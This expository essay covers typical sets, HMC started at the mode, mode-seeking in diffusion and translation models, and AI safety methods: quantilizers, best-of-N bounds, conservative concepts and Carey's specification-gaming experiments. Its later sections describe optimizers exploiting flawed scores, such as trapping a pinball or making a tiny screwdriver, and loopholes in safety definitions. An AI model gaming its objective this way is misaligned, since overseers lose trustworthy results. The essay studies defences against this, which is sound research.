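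Speagle (2019), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods*, gives a similar account of the shell and concludes that these samplers are inefficient at finding the mode. An optimizer is better suited to that task.

### Starting from the mode

Carpenter (2024), in *HMC fails when you initialize at the mode*, tested starting the sampler at the mode, as an engineer who has already found the mode might do. The mathematician Nawaf Bou-Rabee had warned him that this would be a disaster. Each run produced 4,000 draws from a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions. The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise average.

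| Starting point | Step size | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Fixed at 1 | 0 |
| Mode | Fixed at 0.5 | about 20 |
| Random | Fixed at 0.5 | about 2,000 |
| Mode | Adapted during warm-up | about 9,000 |
| Random | Adapted during warm-up | about 9,000 |

The effective size can exceed the number of draws because errors in successive draws can partly cancel.

Carpenter's explanation is that every proposal from the mode has a lower density, and in high dimensions the density falls quickly. This explains the trouble with random-walk Metropolis but not with HMC, where the momentum supplies the energy to climb away from the mode and an exact trajectory would reach the shell in a quarter turn. HMC has trouble because it follows the trajectory in finite steps, which changes the total energy slightly, and the sampler is unlikely to accept a point where the energy has risen by many nats.

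For a standard Gaussian, the first step of size ε raises the energy by about dε⁴/8 from the mode, but by only about dε⁶/32 on average from the shell. With d = 10,000 and a step of 0.5, these rises are about 78 and 5 nats. With a step of 1, they are about 1,250 and 312 nats. Stan labels a trajectory divergent once the rise exceeds 1,000 nats, which happens only from the mode, but a step of 1 would be too coarse from the shell as well. The two runs with a step of 0.5 are therefore the fair comparison, and in those runs the random start is about 100 times better. With Stan's default settings, the sampler begins with small steps and enlarges them later, so starting at the mode does no lasting harm.

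### The dispute over the term

Stan's developers and users often explain such results by saying that a sampler has to find the typical set. Gelman (2020), in *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation*, questioned whether they defined the term consistently, and the argument continued in a Stan forum thread of the same title.

In information theory, a typical set contains sequences of independent draws. Stan's users use the term for single points, so Gelman applied the definition to sequences of length one. The typical set then contains every θ whose log-density is within a chosen margin of the average log-density. In a 10-dimensional standard Gaussian, the average is −14.18 nats and the mode's log-density is −9.19, a difference of just under 5 nats. In Gelman's simulation, a margin of 5 nats covered 97.1% of samples. Covering 99% requires a wider margin, so a typical set with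 that coverage also includes the mode. For a standard Gaussian, a typical set with 99% coverage first excludes the mode at about 16 dimensions.

A commenter named Carlos replied that the coordinates of a point correspond to the symbols in a message, so the sequence has length 10. Betancourt has drawn the same comparison. Daniel Lakeland, another participant, agreed that the comparison works for independent coordinates but pointed out that the unknowns in a real posterior usually depend on one another.

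Gelman also disputes Betancourt's claim that the typical set is the same under any parameterization. Take a d-dimensional standard Gaussian and replace each coordinate θᵢ with φᵢ = exp(θᵢ). The log-density becomes

log p(φ) = −½ Σ(θᵢ + 1)² + constant

so the mode of φ is the point where every θᵢ is −1. That point's squared distance from the centre of θ is exactly d, which gives it exactly the average log-density under the old parameterization. The same point is therefore as typical as possible in one set of coordinates and the most probable point in the other.

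Gelman is right about the definition based on entropy. In a later forum post in *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation*, the writer, apparently Betancourt, concedes that a set defined this way does not transform cleanly and says that averages are the best way to formalize the idea. The typical sets for θ and φ differ, but nearly all samples from the Gaussian belong to both, so either set gives accurate averages.

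Another commenter, Al, asked why anyone should care about the typical set. In 10 dimensions, the points (√10, 0, …, 0) and (1, 1, …, 1) both have the average log-density, and Al saw nothing notable about either. An analyst can average over the samples, and Al noted that Radford Neal never mentions typical sets in his well-known chapter on HMC. Carpenter answered that draws near the mode would give the wrong averages for quantities such as distance and log-density. Carlos thought it would be clearer to tell people to draw from the distribution, since the term "typical set" makes newcomers think they should draw from something else.

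In the same discussion, Neal described a case that causes problems for any account based on a typical log-density. A posterior can have two peaks of equal probability, one narrow and high, the other broad and low. If the broad peak is twice as wide in each of 100 dimensions, its samples have log-densities about 69 nats lower. The kinetic energy averages only about 50 nats, so HMC will hardly ever cross from the narrow peak to the broad one. As in the two-scale mixture of Gaussians, hardly any samples have a log-density near the average, but the posterior averages are still well defined.

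The idea of a typical set explains some behaviour of algorithms, such as why information from near the mode doesn't help a sampler much. The post apparently by Betancourt defends the term on those grounds and says that HMC never computes an explicit typical set. An earlier post in the thread *Concentration of measure and typical sets* likewise argues that the details matter less than the fact that the neighbourhood of the mode describes a high-dimensional distribution badly. But averages and the distribution of log-densities explain the same behaviour without the problems of definition. Gelman proposes talking about the log-density directly, which Stan computes anyway.

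### A set defined relative to the prior

A definition from structural engineering does not depend on coordinates. *Curse of Dimensionality in Bayesian Model Updating* (Li and Liao, 2025) studies how engineers adjust a computer model of a structure to match measurements. Current practice generally stops at about 20 unknowns, and the paper examines what goes wrong beyond that.

They use the ratio of the posterior density to the prior density, which is L(θ)/z. Like the likelihood ratios used in detectors, this ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates. Its average logarithm over the posterior is the information gain G, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. Their high-probability set contains the points where the logarithm of the ratio is within a margin of G. A drawback is that the set depends on the prior as well as the posterior.

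Their worked example has 100 unknowns, a uniform prior on a ball of radius 1, and a Gaussian likelihood with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each direction. The log-likelihood is 0 at the mode, but its posterior average is −50 with a standard deviation of about 7. The set of points whose log-likelihood is within three standard deviations of that average therefore excludes the mode. With 20 unknowns the same rule only just excludes it, so engineers with smaller models would have had little reason to notice that the mode can fall outside the set.

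The formula for G gives about 227 nats here, so the posterior occupies roughly e⁻²²⁷, or 10⁻⁹⁹, of the prior's volume. Random draws from the prior would almost never land in it. Li and Liao conclude that the distance from prior to posterior makes such problems hard, and that the number of unknowns is only one cause of that distance. They base this on a calculation with a Gaussian posterior and did not test it on a real structure, where several peaks or strong dependence between parameters could make the search even harder.

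### Where to average and which points to accept

So little of a 100-dimensional Gaussian's probability lies near the mode that including or leaving out that region has a negligible effect on the average of any ordinary quantity. Carpenter acknowledges in the Stan case study that sets other than the typical set also work for computing averages, including the highest-density region.

Lakeland proposed a sampler that uses the highest-density region directly. As the forum post describes it, the sampler moves in straight lines through the region above a density threshold and bounces off the boundary, without needing a gradient. A second sampler then corrects the uniform draws to match the posterior. The region includes the mode, but this causes no trouble because uniform draws almost never land near the centre. In a 100-dimensional ball, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of the radius.

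A sampler such as HMC only has to draw from each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so it rarely needs to sample the centre. A detector has to classify any record that falls there, even if normal data rarely do. The success of HMC is therefore no evidence that a pump record at the mode is faulty. As with the run of 100 heads, whether to reject the record depends on what else could have produced it.

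Bayesian computation has one use for a typicality test on single points. Carpenter and colleagues designed the Pathfinder algorithm to find good starting points for samplers. It runs an optimizer, whose path usually begins where the density is too low, passes through the range of log-densities that samples have, and continues towards the mode. An early version, described in a forum post, ran short Markov chains from points along the path. If the log-density rose along a chain, its starting point was too far out, and if it fell, the point was too close to the mode. Rejecting points whose density is too high makes sense here because the optimizer is known to produce them.

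## What a search for the most normal input finds

Pathfinder needs an upper limit on density because an optimizer produces its candidates, and an optimizer can find points that would never occur by chance in normal data. The same problem arises in any system that chooses inputs by their score, such as a program that invents a test record to look as normal as possible or proposes pump settings whose predicted readings look normal.

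A false-alarm rate doesn't measure how the detector handles these points, because normal inputs don't land there. Healthy records almost never fall near the centre of a 100-dimensional Gaussian, but a search for the densest record always ends there. Testing the detector on more healthy records therefore wouldn't reveal the problem. Its measured power is not much more informative, because power is an average over whichever foreign inputs the engineer tried.

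A record with every reading exactly average is odd but harmless. Whether a search does harm in practice depends on which inputs trained models rank highest.

### Image models pushed toward high density

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the densest images that a diffusion model can produce. An ordinary diffusion sampler adds a little fresh noise at each denoising step. Their sampler does the same until the noise has fallen to a chosen level, then stops adding any. From there the image y follows

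dy = [f(s) y − g²(s) ∇ log pₛ(y)] ds

where s runs down to zero, pₛ is the density of images with noise level s, and f and g come from the model's noise schedule. If the data were Gaussian, this path would end almost exactly at the densest image that could lie behind the noisy one. For photographs it is only an approximation. An exact method exists under some conditions, but each step would cost at least 6,000 times as much as usual on CIFAR-10 and about 400,000 times as much on 256×256 images. A more thorough search might therefore find images that are denser still.

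The approximation was enough to find very dense images. The table gives average bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

| Training images | Ordinary samples | Densest setting tried |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.44 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces, 256×256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256×256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |

The negative values indicate that the density has spikes narrower than one brightness level, as in Guth and colleagues' model, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the gap for faces is about 987,000 bits per image, and on CIFAR-10 the sampler's images had higher density than all 512 ordinary samples at every noise level tested.

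The images varied with when the sampler stopped adding noise. Stopping early gave blank images, in the middle something like cartoon drawings, and late blurred photographs. The face and church datasets contain no cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1 behaved similarly even when the prompt asked for a photo, but its training images come from the web and surely include drawings.

Karczewski and colleagues then blurred 192 test photographs of faces at six strengths each. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Across all 1,344 images, including the originals, the model's log-likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by its compressed file size. The heavily blurred versions widen the range of both quantities, so the correlation among unblurred photographs may well be weaker. The proposed explanation is intrinsic dimension,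 since a cartoon or a blurred face can vary in fewer directions than a sharp photograph.

A badly fitted model is a good explanation for the cartoons. If the source of the face photographs never produces drawings, the true density there is zero and the model is wrong. Model error is a less certain explanation for the blur, because a real camera can be slightly out of focus, and such pictures may really have higher density than sharp ones. The cause makes little difference to a search, because an optimizer that maximizes a model's density will find dense regions of the true distribution and errors in the model equally well. The errors are likely to be in regions where there was no training data to correct them.

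BigGAN's truncation trick shows that moving moderately toward the mode can improve images, so high density isn't harmful in itself. Other researchers had attributed the success of some diffusion models to avoiding low-density images. Karczewski and colleagues conclude that a good generator must also avoid the highest densities.

A useless image with high density can turn up without a search. The clothing model was tested on only a short list of inputs, and it ranked an all-black image highest. FashionMNIST shows each garment on a black background, so the all-black image looks like that background without a garment. Nalisnick and colleagues say this image partly led them to judge models by typicality.

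### The most probable text

Images are hard to search exhaustively, but short texts can be searched exactly. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) looked for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences under a neural translation model. The model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a translation is the product of its token probabilities. Adding a token can only lower this product, so the search can drop an unfinished translation as soon as it becomes less probable than the best finished one. This makes an otherwise infeasible search manageable.

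For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Practical systems had avoided this result because their searches failed to find the most probable translation. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, and beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial translations. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

| Method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
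|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Length explains much of this. If the model gives each token of a good translation a probability of one half, a 20-token translation has a probability of about one in a million. An empty translation with a probability of one in 100,000 is therefore more probable. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the empty translation was almost always the most probable one.

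Stahlberg and Byrne think the model is at fault because it is biased toward short outputs and fails to represent whether a translation covers the meaning of the source sentence. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable translations were only a little longer than that minimum. With a larger and better model, the empty translation was the most probable for only 25.8% of sentences, which fits their view.

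Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, reply that a perfect model could have the same fault. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but a fraction ε of the training examples contains one of ten equally likely bad outputs, such as a blank. Each bad output has probability ε/10 and each good one (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰, so each bad output is more probable than any good one once ε exceeds about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a model that has learned the true distribution gives the bad outputs the highest probability, although only about one in a trillion of its random samples would be bad. With 20 good abstracts instead of 2¹⁰⁰, the bad outputs would have to make up more than a third of the data.

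The evidence on length supports this account. In a Chinese–English model, the probability of an empty translation fell as the source sentence grew longer, but the empty translation was more often the most probable output. The probability of each good translation must have fallen faster, as expected if longer sentences can be translated in more ways. Better training alone may therefore not make the most probable text a good one, though Yoshida and colleagues agree that the models are imperfect.

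They also ran exact searches on LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023, and on Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it trained to follow instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Alpaca and Guanaco presumably did better because they had learned from complete answers. But for 46 prompts Alpaca's most probable response was a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

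A high probability isn't always a bad sign, though. If we sample from the set of all good 100-word stories and misspell each word with probability 1/10, the result has ten errors on average and no errors with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. The most probable stories are still the ones without errors. This is like the 90% coin, with a correct word in place of heads, but here the equivalent of all heads is what a reader wants. Similarly, Yoshida and colleagues found that when the length was fixed in advance, at up to 12 tokens, the most probable translation was nearly always fluent and relevant as long as the length left room for a full sentence.

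A search for high probability can work if the designer knows what kinds of bad output to exclude. Otherwise, random sampling is safer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) says that text produced by seeking the mode tends to be flat and repetitive. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports the same repetitiveness but notes that greedy decoding is still widely used, which is less surprising given that greedy decoding usually misses the mode.

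### Inputs with a perfect typicality score

A typicality test would reject the blank image and the empty translation if their likelihoods were far enough above average. But a program that searched for the most typical input instead of the densest one could still find something just as strange, because some strange inputs also get the best possible typicality scores.

For a standard Gaussian, the typicality score is perfect at every point whose distance from the centre is exactly √d. In 3,072 dimensions, two such points are

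(55.4, 0, 0, …, 0) and (1, 1, 1, …, 1)

In a real sample of 3,072 values, the largest magnitude is usually around 4. The chance that any value reaches 55.4 is less than one in 10⁶⁶⁰. The vector of ones has no large values, but its average of 1 is about 55 standard errors from the expected 0, and its values don't vary.

If the Gaussian is centred on a plain grey image with brightness 128 and has a standard deviation of 30 brightness levels, the vector of ones corresponds to adding 30 to every pixel value. This gives a plain grey image with brightness 158. The typicality rule gives that image a perfect score but rejects plain grey at 128 because its density is too high. Neither image looks like the static that the distribution produces.

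Most points at distance √d look like static, so a program that picked one at random would probably return static. A program that also has another goal may return something very different. If the engineer asks for the largest possible first value among inputs with a perfect typicality score, the answer is (55.4, 0, …, 0). A density threshold that accepts 95% of samples allows an even larger first value, 56.6. Both rules limit only the total deviation from the centre, so an optimizer can put all of it in a single coordinate.

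Checking more statistics would help. The noise penalties in *STRESSDREAM*, which also check independence and spectrum, should catch both vectors. But Zhang and colleagues proved that every score that can take the same value for different inputs has a blind spot. An optimizer can steer its search toward that blind spot, while inputs from a foreign source would land there only by accident.

### Keeping the best of a few samples

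Another way to control a search is to limit how hard it looks. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N candidates at random from a base distribution, such as a trained generator, and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose some set of bad candidates has probability ε under the base distribution. The chance that at least one of the N draws falls in that set is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ Nε

and the program can't choose a bad candidate it never drew. *BOND* (2024), which trains language models to imitate best-of-N sampling, derives the exact distribution of the winner. Each output's probability is its base probability multiplied by a factor of at most N.

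Jessica Taylor's quantilizer gives a similar guarantee. Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. Because that fraction has total probability q, restricting the choice to it multiplies each action's probability by at most 1/q, so a set of actions with probability ε under the base distribution gets at most ε/q. If costs are never negative, the expected cost also rises by at most a factor of 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base distribution.

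Suppose a program proposes maintenance plans by imitating experienced engineers, and one plan in a million would wreck the pump but get an excellent score. In the worst case, these harmful plans all rank at the top. The table compares the two methods when N equals 1/q and scores follow a bell curve. Scores are measured in standard deviations above the average plan.

| Candidates N | Fraction q | Average score, best of N | Average score, quantilizer | Chance of wrecking the pump, best of N | Chance of wrecking the pump, quantilizer |
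|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.54 | 1.75 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2.51 | 2.67 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 3.85 | 3.96 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 4.86 | 4.95 | 63% | 100% |

An unlimited search would wreck the pump every time. The first hundred candidates give roughly half the benefit of a million, at a tiny fraction of the risk. After that the trade-off gets worse, because the risk grows in proportion to the number of candidates, N, while the score grows very slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that for scores that follow a bell curve, the average gain from N candidates is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations.

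The quantilizer does slightly better than best-of-N for the same bound on risk. This agrees with Taylor's optimality theorem. As *explained simply quantilizers* describes it, no other method does better if all you know about the hidden costs is that their average under the base distribution is below some limit. Best-of-N is easier to run, and the same post recommends it as nearly as good.

Limiting the search for the most normal input also makes its result less extreme. If a program draws 1,000 records from a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian and keeps the one with the highest density, that record usually lies about 7.8 from the centre, compared with 10 for an ordinary record. With a million draws, the distance falls to about 6.7. The values in these records vary less than in most, but the records are real samples, and the chance that the densest of a thousand lies within radius 5 is below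 one in 10¹⁰.

The bound has an advantage over any typicality test because it applies to every property at once. The engineer doesn't have to think of the largest coordinate, the average or the spectrum. Whatever nearly all samples have in common, the winner will very probably have too, as long as N is small compared with one over the share of exceptions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the related point that best-of-N can return only what the base distribution can already produce. It also cites a bound on how far the method moves the distribution, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

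log N − (N − 1)/N

For 100 candidates this is 3.6 nats, however many dimensions the data have.

### Plans and objects that resemble the examples

Some AI safety researchers want to build a preference for normal things into AI systems. Taylor et al. (2016) describe a system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 examples of other objects. The system might discover that extremely tiny screwdrivers are cheap to make and still satisfy its definition of a screwdriver. Its designers would prefer "a pretty average screwdriver". Taylor et al. call a definition that leads the system to make an average one a conservative concept.

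Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, which sets out Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the idea, illustrates it with numbers. Suppose a teacher says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also includes −1 and numbers vastly larger than any example. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" is even more so. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is as narrow as possible, but it isn't simple, and a system that used it could never make anything new. The aim is a simple rule that covers the positive examples and accepts as few other things as possible.

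This is close to the idea of a minimum-volume set, but a density threshold isn't enough to supply the conservative concept when an optimizer chooses the design. Suppose screwdrivers have 100 measurements that follow a standard Gaussian once rescaled. The density rule and the typicality rule both accept a screwdriver that is ten standard deviations shorter than average and exactly average in everything else, just as they accept a pump record with one extreme reading. The designers wanted to rule out this tiny screwdriver. If the system instead drew 1,000 designs from a good model of real screwdrivers and made the shortest, that screwdriver would be only about 3.2 standard deviations shorter than average, which is small but within the range that real screwdrivers cover.

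Taylor et al. see the same weakness in other methods. The object that a classifier most confidently labels a screwdriver may be an adversarial example, which scores highly because of the classifier's mistakes. They suggest reducing each object to a few important features and combining this with anomaly detection, but warn that the network that extracts the features may have adversarial examples of its own. A very sensitive test may instead reject everything the system can make if the system can't get the exact shades of paint in the examples.

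Requiring only a good enough score offers little protection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that an AI system should stop at a satisfactory result instead of seeking the best one. But if the task is to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% confidence, the first plan the system considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and that plan passes. A typicality threshold has the same problem, because it doesn't depend on how the system found the plan. A quantilizer avoids this problem by picking at random from plans that the base distribution would produce.

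Arbital applies conservatism to plans as well as objects. In its example, a system has seen five burritos and has to make one that is safe to eat. A conservative system would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, rather than invent a new machine to assemble the burrito. If an unusual step looks much better than the alternatives, the system can flag it and ask a person first. Flagging seems the more promising use of a detector, because a false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary question.

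What the system measures also matters. A poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical in a photograph, so a system that checks whether the picture is typical can accept both. Arbital therefore proposes applying conservatism to the causes of the picture, but notes that a strong optimizer may still find a loophole in the definition, or a dangerous example that the definition correctly includes.

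### When the base distribution is unsafe

The usefulness of the bounds on limited search depends on the base distribution. If 1 in 100 engineers' plans would wreck the pump, the bound for 100 candidates is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Taylor et al. consider this dependence the main problem with quantilizers. The base distribution has to be safe enough that a random draw does no harm, and capable enough that something in its top 1% solves the task. Such a distribution may not exist for a task that nobody has done before.

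The risk of rare harms also accumulates. A 0.01% chance of wrecking the pump may be acceptable once, but a program that chooses 10,000 plans at that risk has a 63% chance of wrecking at least one pump. If the program applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately to each of ten steps, the tenfold factors multiply, so a particular sequence of steps can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. A disastrous sequence that engineers would follow once in a trillion times could then happen once in a hundred. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

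In practice the base distribution is usually a trained model, so ε is the probability that the model gives to bad outputs, not their frequency in the data. That probability can be too high without visibly lowering the average likelihood. More than half of the samples from Laine and Tomlin's models were unlike the true distribution, and picking the best of several samples could easily favour those.

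*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines a related safeguard that penalizes an AI system for behaving very differently from a learned imitation of a trusted person. It argues that this penalty is unreliable when the imitation is uncertain what the person would do, and proposes a pessimistic imitation instead. The pessimistic imitation gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. But when the models disagree completely, every action gets zero probability and the system has to refuse to act.

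Experiments with quantilizers have given mixed results. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested them on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, using recordings of people as the base distribution. In a pinball game, for example, a player can score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. The quantilizers did better than programs that maximized the flawed score, which exploited it in all three tasks. But they clearly beat simple imitation of the people only in a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, and did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball and in a task where a car has to climb a hill.

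The pinball result is disappointing because that was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The guarantee requires a limit on how much hidden benefit an action can have. Without that limit, the base distribution might have a good average only because a few very beneficial actions offset serious harms, and the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. Carey also notes that the tested quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand recordings, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.
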